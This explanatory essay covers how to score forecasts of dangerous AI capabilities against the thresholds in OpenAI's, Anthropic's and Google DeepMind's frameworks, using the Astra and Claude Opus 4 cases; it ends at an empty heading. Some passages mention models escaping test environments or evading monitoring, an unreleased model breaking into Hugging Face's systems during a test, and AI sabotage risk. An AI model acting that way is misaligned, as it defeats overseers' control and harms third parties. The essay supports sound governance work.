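# How to score forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities when a threshold triggers action

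## Capability thresholds, forecasts and the decisions between them

Forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities predict whether and when AI models will become able to do things that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Several AI companies have specified in advance how capable a model must be before they add safeguards, restrict access or hold back a release. A forecast that a model will soon be that capable is a reason to prepare, and a bad forecast can lead to needless delay or missing protection. Scoring a forecast means comparing it with what happened and putting a number on how good it was. There are several ways to do this, and they can rank the same two forecasters differently.

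A dangerous capability is an ability that a person could use, or that a model could exercise on its own, to cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling such abilities, defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A capability can be dangerous even if no one ever uses it. Whether it counts also depends on what people could do before. For its biological and chemical category, OpenAI compares a model's help with what a person could achieve using the tools available in 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine offered then would not count.

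Companies and lawmakers set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. A crossing occurs when a model reaches a threshold. In biology, one of OpenAI's thresholds is the point where a model can give novices, people with only a basic technical background, meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a similar threshold at significant help for people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. In cybersecurity, a model crosses one of OpenAI's thresholds if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human guidance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this kind of rule an "if-then commitment", meaning that if a model has the ability, the developer applies the stronger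 safeguards. At least twelve companies had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and these frameworks commonly include capability thresholds.

### Three kinds of forecast

Some forecasts predict a model's score on a test. Cybench, for instance, is a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. The AI Digest asked 421 people what share of those tasks the best model would solve by the end of 2025. The median answer was 62% and the result was 82%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Companies use such scores as evidence of whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, but a score is not itself a threshold.

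Other forecasts are of a date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters when AI would match a leading team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. In the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match the virologists.

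The remaining kind of forecast gives the probability that a threshold will be crossed by a fixed date. The AI Digest asked its respondents how likely OpenAI was to raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN) from "medium" to "high" during 2025. The median answer was 30%, and OpenAI did raise it. On the forecasting site Metaculus, nine people answered nearly the same question, and their combined forecast was 40%. The outcome of Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) depended on the rating OpenAI reported, so a model that had the capability but was not reported as having it would have counted as a "no". Some respondents to the AI Digest survey considered the company's incentive to report low ratings as well as the biology.

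All three kinds describe the same process in different ways. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's work, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports two kinds of forecast for this measure. The first is a date. The median expert gave even odds that a model would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) gave even odds by 2028. The second is a value at the end of 2026, for which the experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began in April.

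A simple identity connects the answers. Take the best result so far, which can only rise. To say that some model reaches eight hours by the end of 2030 is to say that the record at the end of 2030 stands at eight hours or more. Write T for the date of the crossing, S(d) for the record on date d and c for the level in question:

P(T ≤ d) = P(S(d) ≥ c)

So anyone who gives a full probability distribution for the record on every date has also given a probability of crossing the threshold by every date. A median alone gives much less information. An expert whose median for the end of 2026 is 3.4 hours might see a 1% or a 15% chance of reaching eight hours by then, and a person deciding whether to prepare for eight hours needs to know which.

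### From forecast to decision to outcome

A forecast has an effect only through the decisions people base on it, such as whether to tighten security now or carry on. It later becomes clear whether an AI system has crossed the threshold. We can judge the forecast against that outcome, or judge the decision it would have led to.

A harbour makes a convenient model. Suppose a port counts a sustained wind of 48 knots as a storm, and the weather service gives a 30% chance of a storm tonight. The harbourmaster closes the port whenever the chance is 20% or more, so tonight she closes it. By morning the wind has reached 48 knots or it has not. Four results are possible, for her and for anyone who has to act on the forecast of a crossing:

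| | The crossing (or storm) occurs | It does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker acts | Correct alarm | False alarm |
| The decision-maker does not act | Miss | Correct quiet |

A false alarm means acting on a threshold crossing that has not occurred or will not occur. A miss means failing to act on one that does occur. The two errors are seldom equally harmful. For the harbourmaster, a false alarm means a night's lost trade, while a miss means boats caught at sea.

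The comparison with closing a harbour is imperfect because an AI company can affect what it forecasts, whereas closing a harbour doesn't change the wind. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development at the most serious capability thresholds until the company has specified adequate safeguards. If a company stopped training early because it expected a model to cross a threshold, the model might never do so. The forecast would then look like a false alarm in the records, even if it had been sound.

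### Two meanings of "threshold"

The harbourmaster uses two cut-offs, 48 knots and 20%, and in everyday English either could be called a threshold. People discussing AI policy often fail to distinguish between these two kinds of threshold.

The 48-knot figure defines what counts as a storm. If the port raised it to 60, storms would be rarer and the weather service would have to issue a new, lower probability. The person who decides whether to close the harbour chooses the 20% figure. If she raised it to 50%, the forecast would not change, but the harbour would stay open tonight. A port full of small fishing boats might close at 10% and one that serves large freighters at 40%, and both could sensibly use the same forecast.

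For AI, the capability threshold corresponds to the 48 knots, and the action probability corresponds to the 20%. The action probability is how likely a crossing must be before a decision-maker should start to act. Medical papers, which have used the idea for longer, call it the threshold probability. Its proper value depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

On the CBRN question, the median forecast was 30%, and the rating went up. A company with an action probability of 20% would have acted on that forecast and had a correct alarm, while a company with an action probability of 50% would have waited and had a miss. Whether the forecast was good enough to act on therefore depends on the company's action probability. Companies publish their capability thresholds in some detail but tend to leave the action probability implicit. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier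 of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused some work on its model Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out a crossing. It confirmed the crossing on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). "Cannot rule out" suggests quite a low action probability but does not give a number.

Two other uses of the word "threshold" cause confusion. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe a compute threshold as an amount of computation used in training, such as the 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act, that serves as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A risk threshold is easy to mistake for an action probability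 because both can be written as percentages, but a risk threshold limits the chance of harm, while an action probability applies to the chance that a model has, or will have, a certain ability. Koessler and her co-authors recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of risk are still unreliable.

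### Base rates, calibration and scoring rules

Suppose a forecaster answers 20 questions about crossings, and a crossing occurs in 4 of them. The base rate, the share of questions in which a crossing occurs, is 20%.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster says 30% on many occasions, a crossing follows on about 30% of them. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, so the single crossing that followed the 30% CBRN forecast does not show that 30% was wrong. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Someone who answered 20% to all 20 questions would be perfectly calibrated on that set, but their answers would not help distinguish the 4 crossings from the other 16 cases.

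A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a single number, which here is a penalty, so lower is better. A badly chosen rule rewards dishonesty. Suppose a forecaster believes a crossing has a 30% chance, and the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the crossing occurs and 0 if it does not. Stating 30% brings an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, while stating 0% brings 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.30, so the forecaster does better by denying any chance of a crossing. If the penalty is instead the square of the distance, stating 30% brings 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 and stating 0% still brings 0.30, so the forecaster does better by stating the honest 30%.

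A proper scoring rule is one that a forecaster cannot expect to improve by stating something other than their real belief. The meteorologist Glenn Brier was the first to look for such a rule, in 1950, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, recount. His solution was the squared distance. With p for the stated probability and y for the outcome, the Brier score of one forecast is (p − y)², and the score of a set of forecasts is the mean. For the CBRN forecast:

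(0.30 − 1)² = 0.49

The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the same forecast scores:

−ln(0.30) ≈ 1.20

If the threshold had not been crossed, the Brier score would have been 0.09 and the log score about 0.36. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 and about 0.69 whatever happens. The Brier score of a single forecast is at most 1, but the log score has no upper limit, so a forecaster who gives 0% to a crossing that then occurs receives an infinite penalty.

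Both rules are proper, and in the long run both rank a forecaster who knows the true probabilities above any rival. Real forecasters don't know those probabilities, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so whoever picks the score has to consider what the forecasts are for.

### Three candidate measures

One way to score a forecast is by the size of its error. In the Cybench forecast, the median respondent predicted 62% and the result was 82%, an error of 20 percentage points. For forecasts of probability, the Brier score and the log score serve the same purpose.

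Another way is to check whether the forecast and the result fell on the same side of the threshold. Suppose a company had promised new safeguards once a model solved 70% of Cybench. The forecast would be wrong, because it was below 70% and the result was above. If the threshold were 50%, the same forecast would be right, because both were above it, and so would a forecast of 99%.

The third candidate is net benefit, which measures whether acting on the forecasts would have done more good than harm. It is the rate of correct alarms minus the rate of false alarms, with the false alarms weighted by the odds of the action probability. At an action probability of 20%, the odds are 0.2/0.8, or one to four, so four false alarms cancel one correct alarm. If acting on a forecaster's numbers in the 20 questions above would have produced 3 correct alarms and 4 false ones, the net benefit is 3/20 − ¼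 × 4/20 = 0.10, the same as for 2 correct alarms and no false ones.

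## What crossing a threshold sets in motion

Calculating net benefit requires an action probability. The obvious place to look for one is the companies' own rules, which state what a company must do after a model crosses a threshold and, less clearly, how sure the company must be before it acts.

### OpenAI's two levels

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three categories of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases the danger from existing kinds of attack, while a model at Critical creates a new kind of threat.

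High and Critical differ mainly in when safeguards must be ready. OpenAI may keep developing a High model under suitable security controls, but it may not release the model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. At Critical, OpenAI must also halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the 2025 version left these safeguards unspecified. That version therefore gave no indication of how long a halt might last.

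The requirements also differ by category. In biology, a High model needs protections against misuse before outsiders can use it. In cybersecurity, it also needs protections against the model's misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company, because a model that can break out of a sealed test environment or get past monitoring could undo the other protections. For self-improvement, High means the model helps about as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, and it triggers only security controls. Critical means the model is a superhuman AI research scientist, or that for several months a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

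The framework uses a different expression of certainty for each kind of action:

| What OpenAI does | How sure it must be |
|---|---|
| Tests a new system under the framework | There is a "plausible chance" that the system reaches a capability threshold |
| Starts work on safeguards | The system "appears likely" to cross one |
| Adds safeguards during development | The model has reached Critical or OpenAI has "forecasted" that it will |
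| Halts further development | The model has reached Critical and OpenAI has not yet specified adequate safeguards |

The standard can reasonably vary between actions. A round of tests is a far smaller burden than a halt, so a lower probability should be enough to justify it, and each action in the table has its own action probability. The second row is harder to defend if "likely" means more than 50%, as it does in everyday use. Safeguards take time to build, and a company that did nothing at a probability of 40% would often not have them ready when they were needed.

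OpenAI also wants its tests to have high precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and high recall, the share of crossings that set off an alarm. Lowering the test score that triggers an alarm usually catches more crossings but also raises more false alarms. The framework does not specify how many extra false alarms OpenAI would accept to avoid one miss, a number that would amount to an action probability.

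### Anthropic's plans and recommendations

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since 8 July 2026, has four capability thresholds. For each, it lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and what Anthropic believes every leading developer should do. Several entries refer to ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a set of protections against misuse of a model and theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

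| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known types of chemical or biological weapon for people with basic technical training | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need for a novel weapon | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on the likeliest threats | The same kind of argument, good enough to cover well-funded groups |
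| AI systems with sensitive access that could plausibly carry out disastrous sabotage | Describe abilities, behaviour and monitoring in regular Risk Reports | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research in key fields, starting with AI itself | Ambitious security projects, full records of critical development work, alignment tests and outside review | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, company insiders and the models' own goals |

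Anthropic does not promise to follow the right-hand column on its own. It argues that if careful developers stop and others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. The division between the columns dates from the February 2026 rewrite, which Williams and Freund analyze in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They explain that earlier versions implied the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, and that the rewrite removed this language. They also report a second reason for the change. Under the old rules, crossing a threshold could bring very costly measures or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed.

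Anthropic still commits to delay in particular circumstances, and that commitment depends on forecasts. It will delay development and release as needed if it has built, or "will imminently develop", a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If Anthropic thought there was a 30% chance that a rival was close behind, it could hardly claim clear evidence, and this commitment would not apply. Anthropic also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors can show strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them. It remains free to pause in other cases.

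The threshold for automated research can itself depend on a forecast. Anthropic will treat it as crossed in either of two situations. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two parts:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the normal rate. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models.
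- It must be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause of the doubling, rather than more staff or computing power, so that a continuing trend would probably bring still greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power in one year and their methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

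The word "expect" means that Anthropic could declare a crossing before any doubling appeared in its data. A forecast of faster progress would not be enough, because the second part must also hold, though it only has to be plausible. The July revision also rules out a crossing when progress is steady or slowing, even if Anthropic estimates that progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic acknowledges in its change log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

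### Warnings before a crossing

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in 2024 and revised since, defines capability thresholds that it calls "critical capability levels". The company's early-warning tests for these include an alert level, meant to signal that a model might reach the critical level before the next round of testing. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert level for a cybersecurity threshold, although Google judged that the model had not reached the threshold itself. The company responded by speeding up its work on safeguards. Such an alert is a forecast with a deadline, so anyone can check later whether the threshold was crossed in that period.

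Similarly, the version of Anthropic's policy in force in May 2025 required a full assessment after a large jump in a model's performance or six months of accumulated improvements. As part of it, staff had to informally forecast how much the test results would rise before the next assessment because of further training and better techniques. Anthropic called these estimates an open research question and aimed to make them reliable enough for judgements of risk.

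### Astra, August to September 2026

OpenAI's response to its model Astra is the clearest case so far of a company acting before it was sure, though it overlapped with a separate security incident. In July another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to make its training systems more secure. That pause was a response to the break-in, not to the separate finding about Astra's abilities.

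On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of tests and expert opinion. It stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection of the model's weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. A White House official told reporters that OpenAI had informed the government that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

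Work that met the new controls could continue, so this was less than a full halt. The framework calls for a halt only once a model has reached Critical, and on 7 August the company knew only that it could not rule this out.

By 18 August some of Astra's training and testing met the stricter standard, but a significant number of tasks were still on hold. OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results, was also on hold until the company restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dated from 2023.

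On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones, during which Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI said in the same statement that Astra's safeguards were now good enough for release, and that its most advanced cybersecurity abilities would at first be limited to a small group of testers.

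OpenAI therefore took the disruptive step 25 days before it confirmed the crossing, and it was already lifting restrictions when it did confirm it. A person deciding whether to pause needed to know the probability, on 7 August, that Astra would prove to be Critical. The wording of a forecasting question also matters. If a forecasting site had asked whether OpenAI would declare a model Critical by the end of August, the answer would have been "no", because the declaration came one day too late.

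### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic had made a similar decision fifteen months earlier, when it released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 protections. The threshold was the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it.

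Anthropic's decision to use stronger protections began with a forecast. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous model, was far enough below the threshold not to need them, but it had improved on some tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company then decided to apply them to its next most advanced model, whether or not it had established that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards ready before the rules might require them, and it expected to need time to improve them. Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons-related tests, and Anthropic could not rule out that it needed the stronger protections.

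Unlike OpenAI in September 2026, Anthropic released the model without having established that it had crossed the threshold. It planned to keep testing and, according to its *Activating ASL3 protections*, might remove or adjust the new safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold. These safeguards included more than 100 security controls and automatic filters that block dangerous answers. A company can switch off a filter after a false alarm, but it cannot recover weeks of paused training. That is a good reason to require less certainty before adding a filter than before stopping a training run.

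### How low is "cannot rule out"?

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with several laws, says that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. The framework gives this as an example of a safety margin but does not say how wide the margin should be.

In ordinary use, to rule something out is to judge it very improbable. A company that acts whenever it cannot rule out a crossing therefore has a low action probability, equal to the highest probability it would still describe as "ruled out". If that probability is 5%, the odds are 0.05/0.95, or one to 19, so the company behaves as if one miss were as bad as 19 false alarms. At 1%, one miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, and at 20%, it is as bad as four. "Cannot rule out" could describe any of these policies, and none of the frameworks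 of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gives a number.

A long enough record of alarms would set an upper limit on a company's action probability. The harbourmaster who closes the port whenever the chance of a storm is 20% or more will get storms on more than 20% of the nights she closes it, because the forecast on some of those nights was 60% or 90%. Similarly, if a company's probabilities were well calibrated and half of its alarms proved correct, its action probability could not be above 50%, though it might be far lower. Astra and Claude Opus 4 are only two cases, and in the second Anthropic acted without knowing the answer, so they provide very little evidence.

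The phrase could also be read as describing the state of the evidence rather than a probability. Some tests can show that a model is below a threshold, because a model that fails them clearly lacks the ability, but a good result does not establish that the model has crossed it, as OpenAI acknowledges. Once models do well on all such tests, a company can no longer rule out a crossing, even if most of its experts think one unlikely. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic warned that there could be a long period in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still could not exclude the risk. On this reading, better tests would reduce false alarms even if the company feared a miss as much as before.

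Even so, each decision to act or wait implies some action probability, and the company's judgement of what counts as "ruled out" can change that probability. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Rather than rely on those judgements alone, it published a report on the risk that the model would carry out sabotage, similar to the report it would have had to produce if the model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, the rewritten policy replaced that threshold with a more demanding one.

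OpenAI applies the same principle on a much smaller scale, specifying a deadline and a response but no precise probability. When its monitoring system raises a top-priority alert about a model's behaviour, staff have 30 minutes to determine conclusively that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses the thresholds. Developers must also report to the state on catastrophic risk, every quarter according to Williams and Freund. SB 53 does not require anyone to forecast when a model will cross a threshold.

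The framework that OpenAI must follow under SB 53 is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from the *Preparedness Framework*. It covers smaller disasters, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Yet its highest level for cyberattacks is worded almost the same as the Critical threshold that Astra crossed. Anthropic also has a separate document for its legal obligations.

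The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does call for forecasts. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security, published in July 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to divide each serious risk into tiers. They must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and combined forecasts. Developers must justify it and state their assumptions and uncertainties.

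An estimate is more useful, and easier to score, as a probability distribution than as a range of dates. If a company writes "between 2027 and 2029" without attaching a probability and the crossing comes in 2030, the estimate was wrong, but no one can say how badly. A regulator also cannot tell from the range when to start preparing. If the company instead gives a 10% chance of a crossing by the end of 2026 and a 35% chance by the end of 2027, a regulator with an action probability of 20% knows it should be ready to act on a crossing by the end of 2027. Anyone can compute a Brier score for both forecasts once those dates have passed.

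## Judging a forecast by the size of its error

Most forecasts of AI capability begin as a number, such as a test score, that someone later compares with a capability threshold. The most direct way to score such a forecast is to measure how far the number was from the result.

### Where the numbers come from

Forecasters usually extend a trend, most simply the trend in scores on a single test. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of extending a trend. Two predicted a test score directly from a model's release date or the amount of computation used to train it. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, such as a model's rating in a contest where people vote between pairs of chatbot answers, and then converted it into a test score. The conversion follows an S-shaped curve because scores stay near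 zero while a test is too hard, then climb, and flatten out near 100%.

Another trend is in the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length a model's time horizon and reports it for success rates of 50% and 80%. Below, "time horizon" means the 50% version. METR fits an exponential trend to these figures, which means that the horizon doubles at a constant interval. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

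Composite indices combine many tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests and fitted one equation to all of them:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Because all models and tests share one scale, the trend can continue after models have mastered the older tests. The leading models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

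### Absolute error and the CRPS

The absolute error of a single-number forecast x is its distance from the result y, or |x − y|. Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best AI agents would solve 66% of Cybench in January 2026. The best result at the end of 2025 was already 82%, so the absolute error was at least 16 percentage points, a little less than the median survey respondent's 20 points. In the group's earlier tests of the same method on older data, the typical error was 9.5 points, but some of those forecasts were for only two months ahead.

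Ho and colleagues ran a similar check on their index. They discarded all data after the start of September 2024, a cut-off they chose because it was about the least favourable for their method. They then extended the earlier trend and compared it with the following year's models. The projection was slightly too low. Every model that set a new record after the cut-off was a reasoning model, a type that works through a problem at length before answering, and the earlier trend showed no sign of the shift to such models.

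Absolute error takes no account of how sure the forecaster was. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends it to a full probability distribution:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the probability that the forecaster gave to a result of z or less, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the result was z or less and 0 otherwise. The squared difference between them is the Brier score for the question "Will the result be z or less?" The integral adds up these Brier scores over every possible z, so the CRPS in effect treats every point on the scale as a capability threshold, all with equal weight.

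Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to scores of 50, 60 and 70, and the model scores 62. Below 50 and above 70 the forecast was certain and correct, so those levels add nothing. The rest of the scale adds the following:

| Levels | F(z) | Was the result z or less? | Squared difference × width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 | 1/3 | No (0) | 1/9 × 10 = 1.11 |
| 60 to 62 | 2/3 | No (0) | 4/9 × 2 = 0.89 |
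| 62 to 70 | 2/3 | Yes (1) | 1/9 × 8 = 0.89 |

The total is 2.89 points. If the forecaster had spread the same chances over 30, 60 and 90, the CRPS would have been 7.33, so needless vagueness worsens the score. If the forecaster had named only 58, F would have jumped from 0 to 1 at 58, the squared difference would have been 1 from 58 to 62 and 0 elsewhere, and the CRPS would have been 4. This equals the absolute error, so a scorer can compare people who give a single number with people who give a distribution.

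### Arguments for measuring error

Scoring a forecast by the size of its error uses all the information in the result. Scoring only whether a capability crossed a threshold of 60 treats results of 62 and 99 the same, even though a forecaster who expected 61 understood the first case far better than the second.

Measuring the size of the error matters most when crossings are rare. Suppose three models score 20, 31 and 45, all below the threshold of 60. One forecaster predicted 22, 30 and 44, and another predicted 5, 12 and 58. Neither predicted a crossing and none occurred, so both have a perfect record if the scorer only counts correct calls, but their average errors are 1.3 and 15.7 points. The scorer can learn from these three results who follows the technology well, without waiting years for a crossing.

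The measure also doesn't depend on where a committee put the threshold. When Anthropic replaced its threshold for automated AI research in February 2026, forecasts about crossing the old one concerned a rule that no longer applied, but a forecast of a test score could still be scored as before.

### A small error can leave no warning

Suppose again that the threshold is 60 and the model scores 62. A forecast of 58 is off by 4 points but gives no warning, while a forecast of 75 is off by 13 and gives a correct warning. The first forecast is much better by absolute error, but a company that relied on that forecast would have been unprepared.

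Asking for distributions solves part of the problem, as the table below shows for three bell-shaped forecasts. The standard deviation measures the width of the curve, and about two-thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the centre.

| Centre | Standard deviation | CRPS when the model scores 62 | Chance given to a score above 60 | Warning at an action probability of 20%? |
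|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 2 | 2.9 | 16% | No |
| 58 | 8 | 2.7 | 40% | Yes |
| 75 | 8 | 8.8 | 97% | Yes |

The first two forecasts have almost the same CRPS, but only one would have led the company to act. The third led to the same correct action as the second but received more than three times the penalty. The CRPS is a proper scoring rule, but it gives accuracy at 40 or 90 as much weight as accuracy at 60, and this company's decision depends only on the forecast at 60. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull, 2025) shows with a simulation that scoring two flawed forecasts by their value to a decision-maker, instead of by their accuracy, can reverse their ranking.

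However, one case proves little about a forecaster. A forecaster who habitually predicts 13 points too high would also predict 63 for a model that scores 50, causing a false alarm. Whether the correct warnings are worth those false alarms depends on the action probability, which absolute error and the CRPS both leave out.

Absolute error also ignores whether a forecast was too high or too low. When the model scores 62, forecasts of 49 and 75 are equally far off, though only the lower one leaves a company unprepared. This matters because forecasters tend to err in the same direction. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters, the public and most AI experts had all expected slower progress. A scorer can reveal this tendency by also reporting the average error with its sign, so that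 overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

### Error in level and error in date

Preparation takes time, so a company needs to know how wrong a forecast was in months as well as in points. If scores rise at a steady rate, the error in date is the error in level divided by that rate. Compare two forecasts:

- On one test, scores rise by 10 points a month, and the forecast is 15 points too low. The crossing comes six weeks earlier than forecast.
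- On another test, scores rise by half a point a month, and the forecast is 3 points too low. The crossing comes six months earlier than forecast.

If a company needs three months to build safeguards and starts three months before the forecast date, the safeguards would be six weeks late on the fast test. On the slow test, the crossing would come three months before the company started, so the safeguards would be six months late. That delay is four times as long, although the slow test's forecast had one-fifth of the error in level.

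The rate of progress on a single scale can also change. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models gained 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. An error of 0.1 units therefore equalled about three and a half months of progress at the earlier rate and less than two at the later one. According to the forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a gap of 1.6 or 1.7 points equalled about three weeks of progress on an index of Anthropic's models that was rising by 29 points a year.

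Errors in date are also lopsided. Suppose a test score is 40, the threshold is 60, and a forecaster expects progress of 5 points a month, so that the score crosses the threshold in four months. If progress is twice as fast, the crossing comes two months early. If it is half as fast, the crossing comes four months late, and if progress stops, it never comes. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, was lopsided in this way. They expected AI agents to match human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. An average of absolute errors in date can therefore depend mostly on a few very late crossings. Anyone computing it must also leave out crossings that haven't happened yet or guess their dates, whereas an error in level can be measured as soon as someone runs the test.

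Some scorers compare the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace instead of using fixed dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario of rapid progress, *AI 2027*, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and concluded that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. A later update, based on more data, raised this to about 75%. At 65%, a development that the scenario put 12 months away would take about 18 months, and at 75% it would take 16. The result also depends on how the scorer averages, since the 65% comes from averaging over categories of prediction, while averaging over individual predictions already gave 75% in the first analysis.

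### The choice of scale

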